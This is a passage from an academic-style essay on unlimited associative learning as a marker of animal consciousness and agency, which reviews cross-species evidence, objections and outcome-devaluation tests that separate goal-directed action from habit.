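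Viruses seem to be a counterexample, because they have unlimited heredity but many biologists don't consider them alive. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* argues that viruses can copy themselves only inside living hosts, so a world containing only viruses could never have arisen. The marker applies to the original way of achieving unlimited heredity, not to later systems that depend on it. The paper answers a similar objection about AI in the same way.

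The case for UAL has the same structure. Ginsburg and Jablonka listed eight hallmarks that, they argue, would together be enough for a living organism to have experiences, and then looked for a single trait that requires all eight.

| Hallmark | Why UAL is thought to require it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility: the senses, memory and evaluation share information | To link a sight, a smell and a reward, the animal must bring them together |
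| Binding: the animal perceives whole objects but can still tell their parts apart | It must represent a compound as one thing |
| Selective attention | It must pick the compound out from everything else around it |
| Intentionality: internal states represent the world and the body | It must represent two things in order to store a link between them |
| Integration over time | It must connect events that happen one after another |
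| An evaluative system | Rewards and punishments can teach it only if it treats some things as good and others as bad |
| Agency and embodiment | It must select actions to learn what follows from them, and it needs a body to act with |
| A self/other distinction | It must separate the effects of its own movements from events in the outside world |

The self/other distinction solves a practical problem for any animal that moves. Whenever the animal turns its head, the whole scene shifts across its eyes. If it couldn't tell this shift from movement in the scene, it would learn many false associations.

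The first step of the argument is that UAL requires the eight capacities, and the second is that these capacities are enough for experience. Some theorists reject the second step, notably those who think that a state is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as being in that state. They could still accept UAL as evidence of agency, because that requires only the first step, which is about how learning works.

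The agency in the table is fairly modest, however, since it amounts to selecting actions in a way that lets the animal learn from the results. The reason for including it also applies only to learning about actions, whereas several features of UAL, such as trace conditioning, can be demonstrated with signals alone. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) make the stronger claim that the abilities making up UAL imply goal-directed behaviour, in which an animal represents the link between its action and an outcome, and represents that outcome as something it wants. That would make UAL a marker of agency in a much more demanding sense, but the claim needs evidence from tests of goal-directed action, because an animal might learn complicated patterns and still respond to them out of habit.

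On this account, an animal with UAL has experiences, but an animal without it may have them too. A newborn baby doesn't yet have all five features, but Bronfman and colleagues still regard it as conscious because it has the kind of brain that evolved to support UAL. They compare the baby to a cell that stays alive for a while after losing its nucleus. They had earlier described the hallmarks as each necessary for consciousness and together sufficient. The 2020 version of the argument drops the claim of necessity, so it is easier to defend but can't identify animals without experience.

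### A minimal architecture

Critics complained that the hallmarks had "almost nothing to do with one another". Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) responded in *The learning-consciousness connection* with a simple model of how the hallmarks fit together, much as Gánti had used his chemoton model to connect his criteria for life. The model has four specialised units, for sensory information, movement, memory and evaluation. Each has two-way connections with a central association unit.

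A bee approaching a flower shows roughly how such a system would work. The sensory unit combines the flower's colour, shape and scent into one pattern. The memory unit holds records of similar patterns, and the evaluation unit rates the flower based on past rewards and the bee's present needs. The association unit combines all this with information about the bee's own movements. The signals it sends back to the other units influence what the bee attends to and does next. If the flower turns out to be empty, the resulting prediction error changes the stored associations.

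This closely resembles the global workspace theory of consciousness, on which information becomes conscious when a central system integrates it and broadcasts it widely through the brain. Birch and colleagues, however, leave out a separate attention network because they think each unit can do its own selecting. They also argue that consciousness doesn't require language or rational planning. People who have temporarily lost their language after brain damage can later report that they were conscious at the time, and some people have no mental imagery but are plainly conscious. Without such abilities, they argue, a human mind would still have something like the minimal architecture, which would be enough for experience.

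The architecture also helps explain what UAL might add to agency, whether or not it produces experience. In the box jellyfish, a single rhopalium can learn to turn the animal away from a faint bar. An animal with the proposed architecture could use the same memory of a place to look for food, avoid a predator or choose a mate, because every unit has access to what the others have learned.

### Which animals have UAL?

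*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* conjectures that most vertebrates have UAL, along with some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). The authors acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete. Separate studies had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish. As far as the authors knew, nobody had tested whether any animal could combine them in second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

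Another gap in the insect evidence is that bees and flies have learned about compounds using vision but have shown second-order conditioning using smells. They might be relying on two separate mechanisms, neither of which amounts to UAL. Trace conditioning with smells is also hard to demonstrate, because some of the odour may linger until the reward arrives. Jablonka and Ginsburg have since written that their literature survey found UAL in "all tested vertebrates". That claim is firmer than the 2020 wording and is best read as a judgement based on the separate abilities.

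Ginsburg and Jablonka think that nematodes, annelid worms and gastropods (snails and slugs) probably lack UAL, but this is tentative. The pond snail *Lymnaea* has shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and Bronfman and colleagues thought that the land snail *Helix* and the slug *Limax* might have UAL.

Brain anatomy provides some independent support. The three groups thought to have UAL all have brain structures that combine information and store memories of complex patterns. These structures differ between the groups, and include the hippocampus in vertebrates, the mushroom bodies in insects, and the vertical and superior frontal lobes in octopuses. If the conjectured distribution is right, the simplest interpretation is that UAL evolved separately in each of the three groups.

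Jablonka and Ginsburg now also allow that UAL may have evolved only twice, with vertebrates and arthropods inheriting it from a shared ancestor. But any ancestor shared by vertebrates and arthropods was also an ancestor of the molluscs, so early molluscs would have had to lose UAL before the coleoids evolved it again. The lineages of worms and snails that lack UAL would also have had to lose it.

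### The Cambrian explosion

If all or most living vertebrates have UAL, their common ancestor probably had it too, which would mean that UAL arose in vertebrates by the Cambrian. Ginsburg and Jablonka also use fossils with well-preserved brains to date UAL to the Cambrian in both arthropods and vertebrates. Coleoids appeared about 250 million years later.

The Cambrian was also when most of the major animal groups appeared and diversified, and Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that associative learning was one of the causes. An animal that can learn can respond to a new food or danger within its own lifetime. This lets it move into a new habitat, and natural selection can then adapt its descendants to living there. Learning also makes predators more effective and prey harder to catch, which puts pressure on the species they interact with to change. As associative learning grew more powerful,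 the resulting arms races would have sped up.

The hypothesis meets two requirements for a major transition. It identifies an immediate benefit, since an animal that learns well finds more food and escapes more often, and it explains how the change could have affected later evolution. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that the effects reached even species that can't learn in this way. The giant prickly stick insect resembles an ant when it hatches and crumpled leaves as an adult. They contend that such detailed disguises could evolve only if other animals perceived complex patterns and picked out the poorer imitations. But a predator that checked colour, shape and movement separately would also favour insects that matched on all three, so camouflage is weak evidence for learning about compound stimuli.

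Ginsburg and Jablonka concede that no experiment can test whether learning drove the Cambrian explosion, but they think researchers can test whether UAL caused other traits to evolve. An animal that learns easily will also learn false alarms and flee from harmless things that resemble dangerous ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore predict that the genes involved in learning evolved together with genes that limit stress and genes that help animals forget.

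Conditioning experiments on cnidarians make it harder to date the origin of associative learning. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues knew of only one report of conditioning in cnidarians, which nobody had replicated, and they thought limited associative learning had probably evolved in the early Cambrian. By 2021 Birch and colleagues placed its origin in the preceding Ediacaran period, in animals with very simple brains. If anemones and bilaterians inherited it from a common ancestor, it is older still and existed more than 100 million years before the Cambrian began. Associative learning alone would then be a poor explanation for the Cambrian explosion, and the hypothesis would have to rely more on UAL.

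### Five transitions with blurred edges

UAL is one stage in a longer history. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, identify five major transitions in how nervous systems learn, a different five from those that Barron and colleagues propose:

1. from learning in organisms without neurons to learning in the first animals with them;
2. to limited associative learning, which they link to a centralised nervous system and a simple brain;
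3. to unlimited associative learning, which they link to experience, a hierarchically organised brain and dedicated networks for memory and value;
4. to imagination, which allows animals to plan and to learn by choosing among imagined events;
5. to human culture and thought based on symbols.

The fourth transition resembles the step to Dennett's Popperian creatures, which try out actions in their heads. The second transition is hard to reconcile with the 2023 anemone experiment, because *Nematostella* has no brain. Either limited associative learning doesn't need a centralised nervous system, or the anemone learned in some simpler way that the test didn't rule out.

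Ginsburg and Jablonka describe these as qualitative changes, but accept that there are always grey areas around a transition. Birch and colleagues suggest that life began gradually, and suspect that the same may be true of consciousness. A chemoton without its information-carrying molecule would be a borderline case of life, and some animals may be borderline cases of consciousness. In the terms used for traits, this makes experience graded near the boundary, though there can still be clear cases on either side, just as a bacterium is definitely alive and a sugar molecule definitely isn't.

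As a transition marker, UAL can give only a latest date for the origin of experience, not how fast experience evolved. Human language would also be a marker of experience, but a nearly useless one, because it would show only that experience arose no later than modern humans did. UAL moves that limit back to the Cambrian, if the conjecture about vertebrates is right. The eight capacities could have accumulated over the hundred million years before then, or could have come together fairly fast. Ginsburg and Jablonka call associative learning a leap in adaptability, but they are describing what it made possible, not how fast it evolved.

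It is conceivable that UAL evolved gradually. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, argue that complex abilities must have evolved through selection on variations in simpler mechanisms. They focus on chunking, in which an animal joins separate elements into a unit and then links that unit to others. Natural selection could adjust this process gradually, for example by changing how readily an animal forms chunks. An animal that could combine two features would be able to solve the problem of A and B long before its descendants could learn about something as complex as a flower.

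## How well unlimited associative learning holds up

Researchers have partly tested two of the claims behind UAL. The first is that its five features occur together, so an animal with one probably has the others. The second is that people can't learn in these ways about things they aren't aware of. Several philosophers doubt that UAL would work as a marker even if both claims were true.

### Do the five features go together?

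*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* makes three predictions about the features. As a young animal develops, gaining one feature should help it gain others. Species that have one should be more likely to have the rest. Brain damage that impairs one should also impair the others to some extent, even if it spares simpler learning. The paper allows for exceptions, such as a lineage in which one feature evolved alone.

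Existing studies allow a rough comparison between species. In the table, a dash means the 2020 paper cites no experiment on that feature, although one may exist.

| Animal | Novel stimuli | Compound stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Trace conditioning | Quick change of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | Yes, with odours | Yes, with colours and odours | Yes |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with odours | Yes, with colours and odours | – |
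| Goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Octopus, cuttlefish | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pond snail (*Lymnaea*) | – | Not tested, as far as the authors knew | Yes, with tastes | – | Weak evidence |
| Sea slug (*Aplysia*) | No evidence | – | – | – | – |
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | Unclear | Not shown | – | – | Weak evidence |

The evidence is most complete for honeybees. *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees* (Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota, 2018) makes it less likely that they rely on separate mechanisms for sights and smells. The bees in the study solved a negative patterning problem that combined a visual stimulus with an odour, so they must have treated the combination as a single stimulus.

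Evidence for trace conditioning in fruit flies now comes from experiments with visual cues as well as odours. In *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*, flies learned to avoid a colour that had disappeared before an electric shock began. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, cites later evidence that flies can learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds after a visual cue.

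The row for octopuses and cuttlefish is empty because the 2020 paper bases its claim about them on a survey in Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book and doesn't list individual experiments.

The pond snail could provide the most informative test. It has shown second-order conditioning, so if the features occur together, it should also be able to learn about compound stimuli. The other results for the snail are weak evidence either way. In the taste-aversion procedure described in *Comparison between relative and absolute quantitative real-time PCR applied to single-cell analyses*, snails receive sugar for 15 seconds, immediately followed by an unpleasant salt solution, so they don't have to learn across a time gap. In *Interneuronal mechanisms for learning-induced switch in a sensory response*, snails changed their response to sugar after researchers repeatedly paired it with unpleasant touches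 that came after it. That is a change of value, but it took many trials, and sugar is a food signal that snails respond to from the start.

Experiments on nematodes have a similar limitation. Pribic, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Two Opposing Responses*, paired a vibrating tone with a blue light that followed two seconds later. The tone makes these worms back away even without training, so it isn't a novel stimulus in the sense UAL requires. The researchers also call their method delayed conditioning, a term that normally means there is no gap between the two stimuli.

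The features in the table seem to occur together, since the animals with good evidence for one mostly have good evidence for several. Differences in research effort may explain part of this pattern but can't easily explain all of it, because *Aplysia* and *C. elegans* are among the most intensively studied animals in neuroscience. The bigger weakness is that experimenters have mostly tested the features separately, on different individuals and with different stimuli. There is also very little evidence about animals that might have two or three of the features, and studying them would show whether the features do occur together.

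### Testing two features in the same bees

Another approach is to ask whether individuals that are good at one feature are also good at another. Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, gave bees two tasks. The reversal task tests how well a bee can revise values. Bees learned that one stimulus meant sugar and another didn't, and then the researchers swapped the two. The negative patterning task tests learning about compounds. The four experiments used free-flying and harnessed bees, and colours and odours. Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*, repeated the experiment with free-flying bees and colours.

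The table shows how strongly performance on different tasks correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The "simple task" is the first half of the reversal task, before the swap.

| Experiment | Simple task and patterning | Reversal and patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flying, colours (2023) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Free-flying, odours (2023) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Harnessed, colours (2023) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
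| Harnessed, odours (2023) | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Free-flying, colours (2026) | 0.61 | 0.33 |

All the correlations in the middle column were statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column were. Kuklovsky and colleagues take this as evidence that flexibility and learning about compounds depend on separate modules in the bee's brain. The data are too limited to establish that, because the free-flying experiments compared reversal and patterning in only 20 to 27 bees each and would usually miss a real correlation of 0.2 or 0.3. All five correlations were also positive.

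But these weak correlations don't give UAL much support either. Free-flying bees that did well on the simple task tended to do better on both of the harder ones. If that were the only connection between reversal and patterning, we would expect correlations of about 0.22, 0.28 and 0.38 in the three free-flying experiments. The actual correlations were 0.25, 0.19 and 0.33, so there is no sign of a link between the two beyond a general ability to learn.

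This is an indirect test, because all bees might share the mechanisms that UAL requires and differ in skill for other reasons. Studies of the mechanisms themselves have had mixed results. *Trace conditioning in insects* (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013) reports that fruit flies need a particular enzyme for ordinary conditioning but not for trace conditioning, so the two differ at the molecular level. But trace conditioning seems to depend on the mushroom bodies, where information from different senses comes together, which fits the idea that it shares mechanisms with learning about compounds. In mammals, damage to the hippocampus often impairs trace conditioning and spares ordinary conditioning, but some researchers think this is only because trace tasks are harder.

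Trace conditioning also comes in degrees. In experiments with odours, honeybees have bridged gaps of 5.5 seconds and fruit flies gaps of 15 seconds, although the methods differed. Bees that first learned with a short interval could then learn with a longer one that was otherwise too hard for them, and flies learned better when the intervals grew from trial to trial than when they shrank. Natural selection could have lengthened this kind of memory gradually.

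### Learning without awareness in people

Only people can tell researchers what they experienced, so the link between UAL and experience has to be tested on them. Much of the evidence comes from teaching people to blink, as the rabbits did, at a tone that predicts a puff of air. If UAL requires experience, people who are unaware of the tone or its connection with the puff should fail to learn when there is a gap between the tone and the puff, but may still learn when the two overlap.

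The psychologists Robert Clark and Larry Squire published supporting evidence in 1998. As Gottlieb describes their trace experiment, only people who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in time, and a distracting film interfered with learning. In a follow-up study in 2000, some people tried to predict the puff after each tone and others tried to predict their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff learned the trace response.

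These experiments don't separate awareness from attention. Watching a film draws attention away from the tone, and predicting one's own blinks might too. But people can pay attention to things they don't consciously see. In blindsight, brain damage removes conscious vision from part of the visual field, yet some patients can direct attention to the blind area and so do better on tasks there. The 2020 paper predicts that such patients can't do the kinds of learning that make up UAL with anything shown in the blind area. Testing this would be better than using a film, because blindsight removes awareness without distracting the patient.

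Some results go against the prediction. In a 2012 experiment by Anat Arzi and colleagues, sleeping people heard tones paired with pleasant or unpleasant smells, in a trace procedure. They began to sniff in response to the tones alone, and sniffed more strongly at tones that had been paired with pleasant smells. They still did so after waking, without knowing they had learned anything. Sleepers may be dreaming, so they don't necessarily lack all experience, but they couldn't report the link they had learned.

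Dylla and colleagues also cite trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no outward sign of awareness. Some researchers see this as learning without awareness, while others think it shows that the patients who learned were partly aware. The second interpretation assumes that trace conditioning requires awareness, so anyone who adopts it can't also use these patients to test that assumption.

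Other experiments use masking, in which a second image follows a briefly shown picture so quickly that people report not seeing the picture. Birch and colleagues cite three lines of evidence that some kinds of learning about a stimulus require awareness of it: Clark and Squire's work on trace conditioning, a 2018 study of reversal learning by Travers, Frith and Shea, and a 2021 study of instrumental conditioning by Skora and colleagues. They describe the evidence as inconclusive but mostly supportive, and point out that nobody has shown a person performing the whole UAL package without awareness.

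However, masking may also block simpler learning, which UAL's supporters predict can survive without awareness. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Mertens and Engelhard suggesting that even basic fear conditioning may need awareness, and a 2023 study by Skora and Scott suggesting that all instrumental learning in people does. If so, the need for awareness doesn't separate unlimited from limited learning in people.

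Jablonka and Ginsburg offer two explanations. Human brains may involve consciousness even in tasks that don't require it, just as we feel ourselves blink although blinking is a reflex. In that case, people are a poor guide to whether simpler animals need consciousness for the same tasks. Alternatively, simple instrumental learning may itself be a sign of experience, in which case UAL is too strict a criterion and the transition to experience could have happened earlier. The human experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that people will fail to learn about masked pictures.

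All of this concerns experience and tells us much less about agency. The instrumental experiments come closest because they involve choosing actions. If people can't learn which action to take in response to a picture they haven't consciously seen, then human action selection normally depends on awareness when the cues are new. But a fly or a snail might select actions in some other way. A person who does learn the right response may be acting out of habit rather than pursuing a result, and a masking experiment alone can't show which.

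### Objections to UAL as a marker

*Biology & Philosophy* published nine commentaries on the 2020 paper. The most important one for agency is *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* (2021), in which the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that about half of UAL only restates the hallmarks it is supposed to indicate. In her view, learning about compounds tests binding, trace conditioning tests integration over time, and learning from rewards tests whether an animal has an evaluative system. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticised rival theories for redescribing their own criteria, and Irvine thinks UAL has the same fault.

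A redescription can still be a useful test, but it limits what each result can show. If trace conditioning only tests integration over time, an animal that passes has shown only that it can integrate information over time. Passing is evidence of the other hallmarks only if the abilities reliably occur together, so the strength of the whole argument depends on how closely they are correlated.

Irvine also objects that UAL is a poor test of the remaining hallmarks, which include agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other. She thinks these amount to an animal representing how its body moves through space and choosing actions to reach goals. How well an animal learns associations doesn't directly measure whether it can control a complicated body as its surroundings change. She proposes a separate marker, or at least a separate set of tests, for these abilities.

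Birch and colleagues reply that an animal could be conscious without a three-dimensional picture of itself in space, for example if it experienced only smells and touches. They also think the idea of a point of view is close to the self/other distinction, which UAL already requires. This is a reasonable defence of UAL as a marker of experience, but it doesn't explain how a test of learning would show that an animal chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Irvine's criticism seems right on that point.

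Jon Mallatt, a biologist who broadly supports UAL, had the opposite worry, that the proposal was too cautious. UAL can't show that an animal lacks experiences, so Mallatt wanted to add a negative marker, under which an animal without integrated internal maps of its body and the outside world would not count as a serious candidate for consciousness. Birch and colleagues declined because they hoped researchers with different theories could agree on UAL if it involved fewer claims. They took the same approach to plants. Although the only study reporting associative learning in pea plants failed to replicate, they say only that there is no positive evidence that plants are conscious.

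This caution rules out one of the most obvious tests of UAL as a marker, because finding an animal that has experiences but lacks UAL wouldn't refute a purely positive marker. Jablonka and Ginsburg have since moved somewhat closer to Mallatt's view. They now write that organisms with nothing like the UAL architecture are unlikely to be sentient, and they include cnidarians along with plants, fungi and single cells. The anemones that learned to link light with shock would therefore probably have no experiences, unless simple conditioning turns out to be a sign of experience.

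It is also unclear how widely the cautious version would be accepted. Gottlieb examines what the main theories of consciousness imply about trace conditioning. Under global workspace theory, it is good evidence of consciousness, because bridging the gap between stimuli seems to require holding the first one in a widely shared working memory. Most higher-order theories don't support that inference, because they require an animal to represent its own mental states, and a fruit fly that bridges a 20-second gap has given no sign of doing that.

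A more radical objection is that experience is far older than UAL. Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022) argue in *All living organisms are sentient* that every organism has feelings in the form of states of preference, and that bacteria learn, remember and solve problems. In a commentary on UAL, they accept that its components are real and important but treat them as later additions to an existing capacity.

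Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that this confuses cognition with sentience. They agree that all living things gather, store and use information, and that single cells can learn by habituation. They also agree that organisms have internal states that matter for their survival, but deny that such states have to be felt. They then ask Reber and colleagues what an unconscious bacterium would be like, and how an anaesthetised animal, whose cells are still alive, differs from an awake one if every living cell is sentient. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that bacteria lack feelings. The two sides largely agree about what bacteria do, so the dispute hardly changes the evidence about agency.

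### A package or an accumulation of parts?

Louis Irwin's objection bears more directly on whether the change was gradual. He suggests that three capacities are enough for the simplest consciousness: binding features into wholes while telling them apart, selective attention, and a sense of self. In his view, working memory, flexible values, goal-directed behaviour and the other capacities came later and produced the richer consciousness that UAL detects, so UAL marks a late stage in a long accumulation.

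Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that Irwin's three capacities already contain the others. For example, an animal can't bind a sight to a smell without a way for the senses to share information and a memory to hold one while it processes the other. This is plausible for basic versions of each capacity. But a basic memory might last half a second and a good one 20 seconds, and Jablonka and Ginsburg themselves ask how long working memory has to last and how unified the sense of self has to be. All the capacities could have been present in weak forms from early on and then improved separately, which would be gradual even if none of them ever existed alone.

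Jablonka and Ginsburg say they are not committed to either gradual or sudden change. They point out that the Cambrian explosion took millions of years but was still very fast by geological standards.

The evidence slightly favours the view that the parts were assembled gradually, mainly because trace conditioning varies by degrees and the bee experiments found no special link between two of the features. It doesn't rule out a major transition, since parts that evolved gradually could have had large consequences once an animal had all of them. To find out whether the features evolved together, researchers would need to test each animal on all five tasks with the same kinds of stimuli, and to do this in snails, worms and less-studied arthropods as well as in bees. If most species had either nearly all the features or almost none, that would favour the features having evolved together, while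 many different mixtures would favour separate origins.

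## Goal-directed action and how it is tested

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it. Alternatively, the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because pressing has produced food there before. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. The two look the same and normally both get the rat fed, so experimenters can tell them apart only by changing something, such as how much the rat likes the food or whether the lever still works.

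Researchers have long disagreed about which animals act to achieve goals. Blaisdell's *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2017) begins with Edward Thorndike, who thought that rewards simply strengthen responses, and goes on to Edward Tolman, who thought that rats act with a purpose. The dispute is about agency, and the tests described below can't show whether an animal has experiences, because it could pass all of them without feeling anything.

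### Belief and desire

Since 1990 much of this work has relied on two criteria proposed by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. A goal-directed action must depend on a belief that the action causes a particular result and on a desire for that result. These beliefs and desires are internal states that guide behaviour, and an animal doesn't need language to have them.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs, and that the criteria take too little account of its natural way of life. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept the first point. But they note that people readily explain almost any behaviour by beliefs and desires, even the way sunflowers turn towards the light, so researchers need to specify when they would abandon such an explanation. An animal's natural setting is also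 the worst place to look for beliefs and desires, because evolution has made even automatic behaviour appear sensible there.

Each criterion has its own test. To test for the belief, experimenters weaken the link between action and result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then gets the same food whether or not it presses. If it pressed because pressing produced the food, it should now press less. To test for the desire, experimenters leave the link alone and make the result unwanted, a method called outcome devaluation. Researchers can run both tests on the same rats, as *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* shows.

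### The 1981 experiment

The classic devaluation experiment comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They ran it twice with small variations:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave every rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after eating. For the experimental group this was the food it had pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food.
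3. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing brought nothing. The experimental group pressed less than the control group.
4. In later tests, the experimenters confirmed that both groups had acquired equally strong aversions.

The free food serves as a control. All the rats had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite can explain why the groups behaved differently. Their treatment differed only in whether the food they came to dislike was the one they had earned by pressing.

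The third step has to take place without food. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, each press would have an unpleasant result, and even a purely habitual response would weaken. Because no food came, the rats never experienced a press followed by the spoiled food. To press less from the start, they had to combine two memories, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

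A gentler version lets the animal fill up on the reward before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one of two flavours of a nutritional drink for 45 minutes beforehand. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had learned to press for than after filling up on the other. The experimenters tested each mouse both ways, so they could compare it with itself.

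### How practice turns an action into a habit

In 1982 Adams found that the effect of devaluation can disappear with practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once their food had become unpleasant, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. According to the usual interpretation, given in *Investigating habits*, a response driven by an expected result should change with the value of that result, whereas a fixed response to a stimulus should not. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* models similar data from rats that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards.

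This change doesn't always occur. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 and 1988 that rats could remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. Dickinson has proposed that the difference depends on whether the animal has a choice of actions. On his account, an animal that presses one lever at a high, steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of what pressing causes. It would keep getting that information if it switched between two actions.

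An experiment with preschool children fits his explanation. The children learned two actions that produced different video clips, and the experimenters then showed them one of the clips until they were tired of it. Children who had practised with both actions available chose the action that produced the other clip. Children who had practised the actions one at a time chose both equally often, although they had performed each action as many times as the first group.

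### Stored and computed values

The difference between habits and goal-directed actions can be put formally. A common model of habit gives each action a single stored value, *Q*, and adjusts it after every attempt:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is what the latest attempt was worth and *α* is the learning rate. Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this rule updates by prediction error. It stores how good the action has been but not what the action produced.

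A goal-directed system works out the value when it needs it:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

To evaluate an action *a*, a goal-directed system takes each possible outcome *o*, multiplies the probability that *a* will produce it by what *o* is worth now, and adds up the results. The probabilities correspond to what Heyes and Dickinson call belief, and the current worth to what they call desire.

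Suppose pressing a lever brings a food pellet half the time, a sip of sugar water a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. A hungry rat values a pellet at 8 and a sip at 5. It could also groom itself, which is always worth 1. After long training, the stored value of pressing is about 5. Experimenters then make the rat ill after it eats pellets, so that a pellet is now worth −6.

| | Stored value of pressing | Computed value of pressing |
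|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
| After the illness | 5 | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.2 × 5 = −2 |

A rat that uses the computed value stops pressing at once and grooms, while a rat that uses the stored value keeps pressing. In a test without food, each press is worth 0, so with *α* at 0.1 the stored value falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and drops below the value of grooming after 16 presses. The stored value would fall in the same way if the pellets had never made the rat ill. If the test included food, each press would be worth −2 on average, and the habitual rat would stop after about nine presses, so it would look more like a rat that uses the computed value.

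Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first method model-free and the second model-based, because the second needs a model of what actions lead to. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* reports both kinds of evidence for the second method in people. In a test without reward, they immediately chose a stimulus less often if it had led to a devalued outcome, and they also made model-based choices in a task with a sequence of decisions.

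### Misleading passes and failures

An animal can fail a devaluation test even though its action is goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar water while hungry and then become thirsty instead. The rats' behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed both sugar water and dry pellets while thirsty, even though we might expect thirst alone to make the sugar water more attractive. Similarly, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that rats that were no longer hungry pressed a lever less only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Rats apparently have to taste something in their new state to learn how much they want it. An experimenter who didn't give them that chance could wrongly conclude that they had no goal.

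An animal can also pass a devaluation test for the wrong reason. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats were injected with a drug that made them ill immediately after their first session with sugar. The other half got the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after the sugar session. Those that tasted the sugar again before the test then cut back on the first action, but the extra taste made no difference to the second.

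Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward are partly under Pavlovian control, meaning that they depend partly on whether classical conditioning has made the surroundings attractive or unattractive. If a rat presses a lever less because the area around the food has become repellent, it doesn't need to know that pressing causes anything. This complicates comparisons between species, because many experiments measure how readily an animal approaches food or a signal for it.

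*Animal emotion* describes behaviour that is easily mistaken for purposeful action. If a key regularly lights up before food arrives, a pigeon will start pecking the key as though it were food, even though it doesn't have to peck to get the food. The same kind of feeding behaviour has disrupted the tricks of animals being trained for shows and advertisements, including tame raccoons.

### Chicks that chased their food away

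One way round this problem is to make the food move away when the animal approaches it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, which had to reach a familiar food cup in a narrow alley. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further than usual. For the rest, it moved twice as far. When one of these chicks walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated 20, so the chick could reach it only by walking away and letting it catch up. For some chicks only the cup moved, and for others all the visible surroundings moved with it.

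| What moved | How far it moved | Successful trials | Success once nothing moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the surroundings | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| The cup alone | Twice as far as the chick | 35% | 100% |
| All the surroundings | Half as far as the chick | 94% | 96% |
| The cup alone | Half as far as the chick | 99% | 100% |

The chicks had 100 trials over ten days, starting close to the cup and moving further back only after four successes in a row. When the cup alone moved twice as far as the chick, all but one of the chicks eventually managed four in a row from the furthest starting place by walking to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they could meet the cup. They later got worse because they began turning towards the cup too early, which drove it away. When all the surroundings moved twice as far as the chick, half the chicks never managed four in a row, even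 from the nearest starting place. One chick in this group succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by standing sideways, ignoring the cup and sidestepping until it was opposite the tape. But if it lowered its head at the wrong moment and saw the cup, it chased the cup away like the others.

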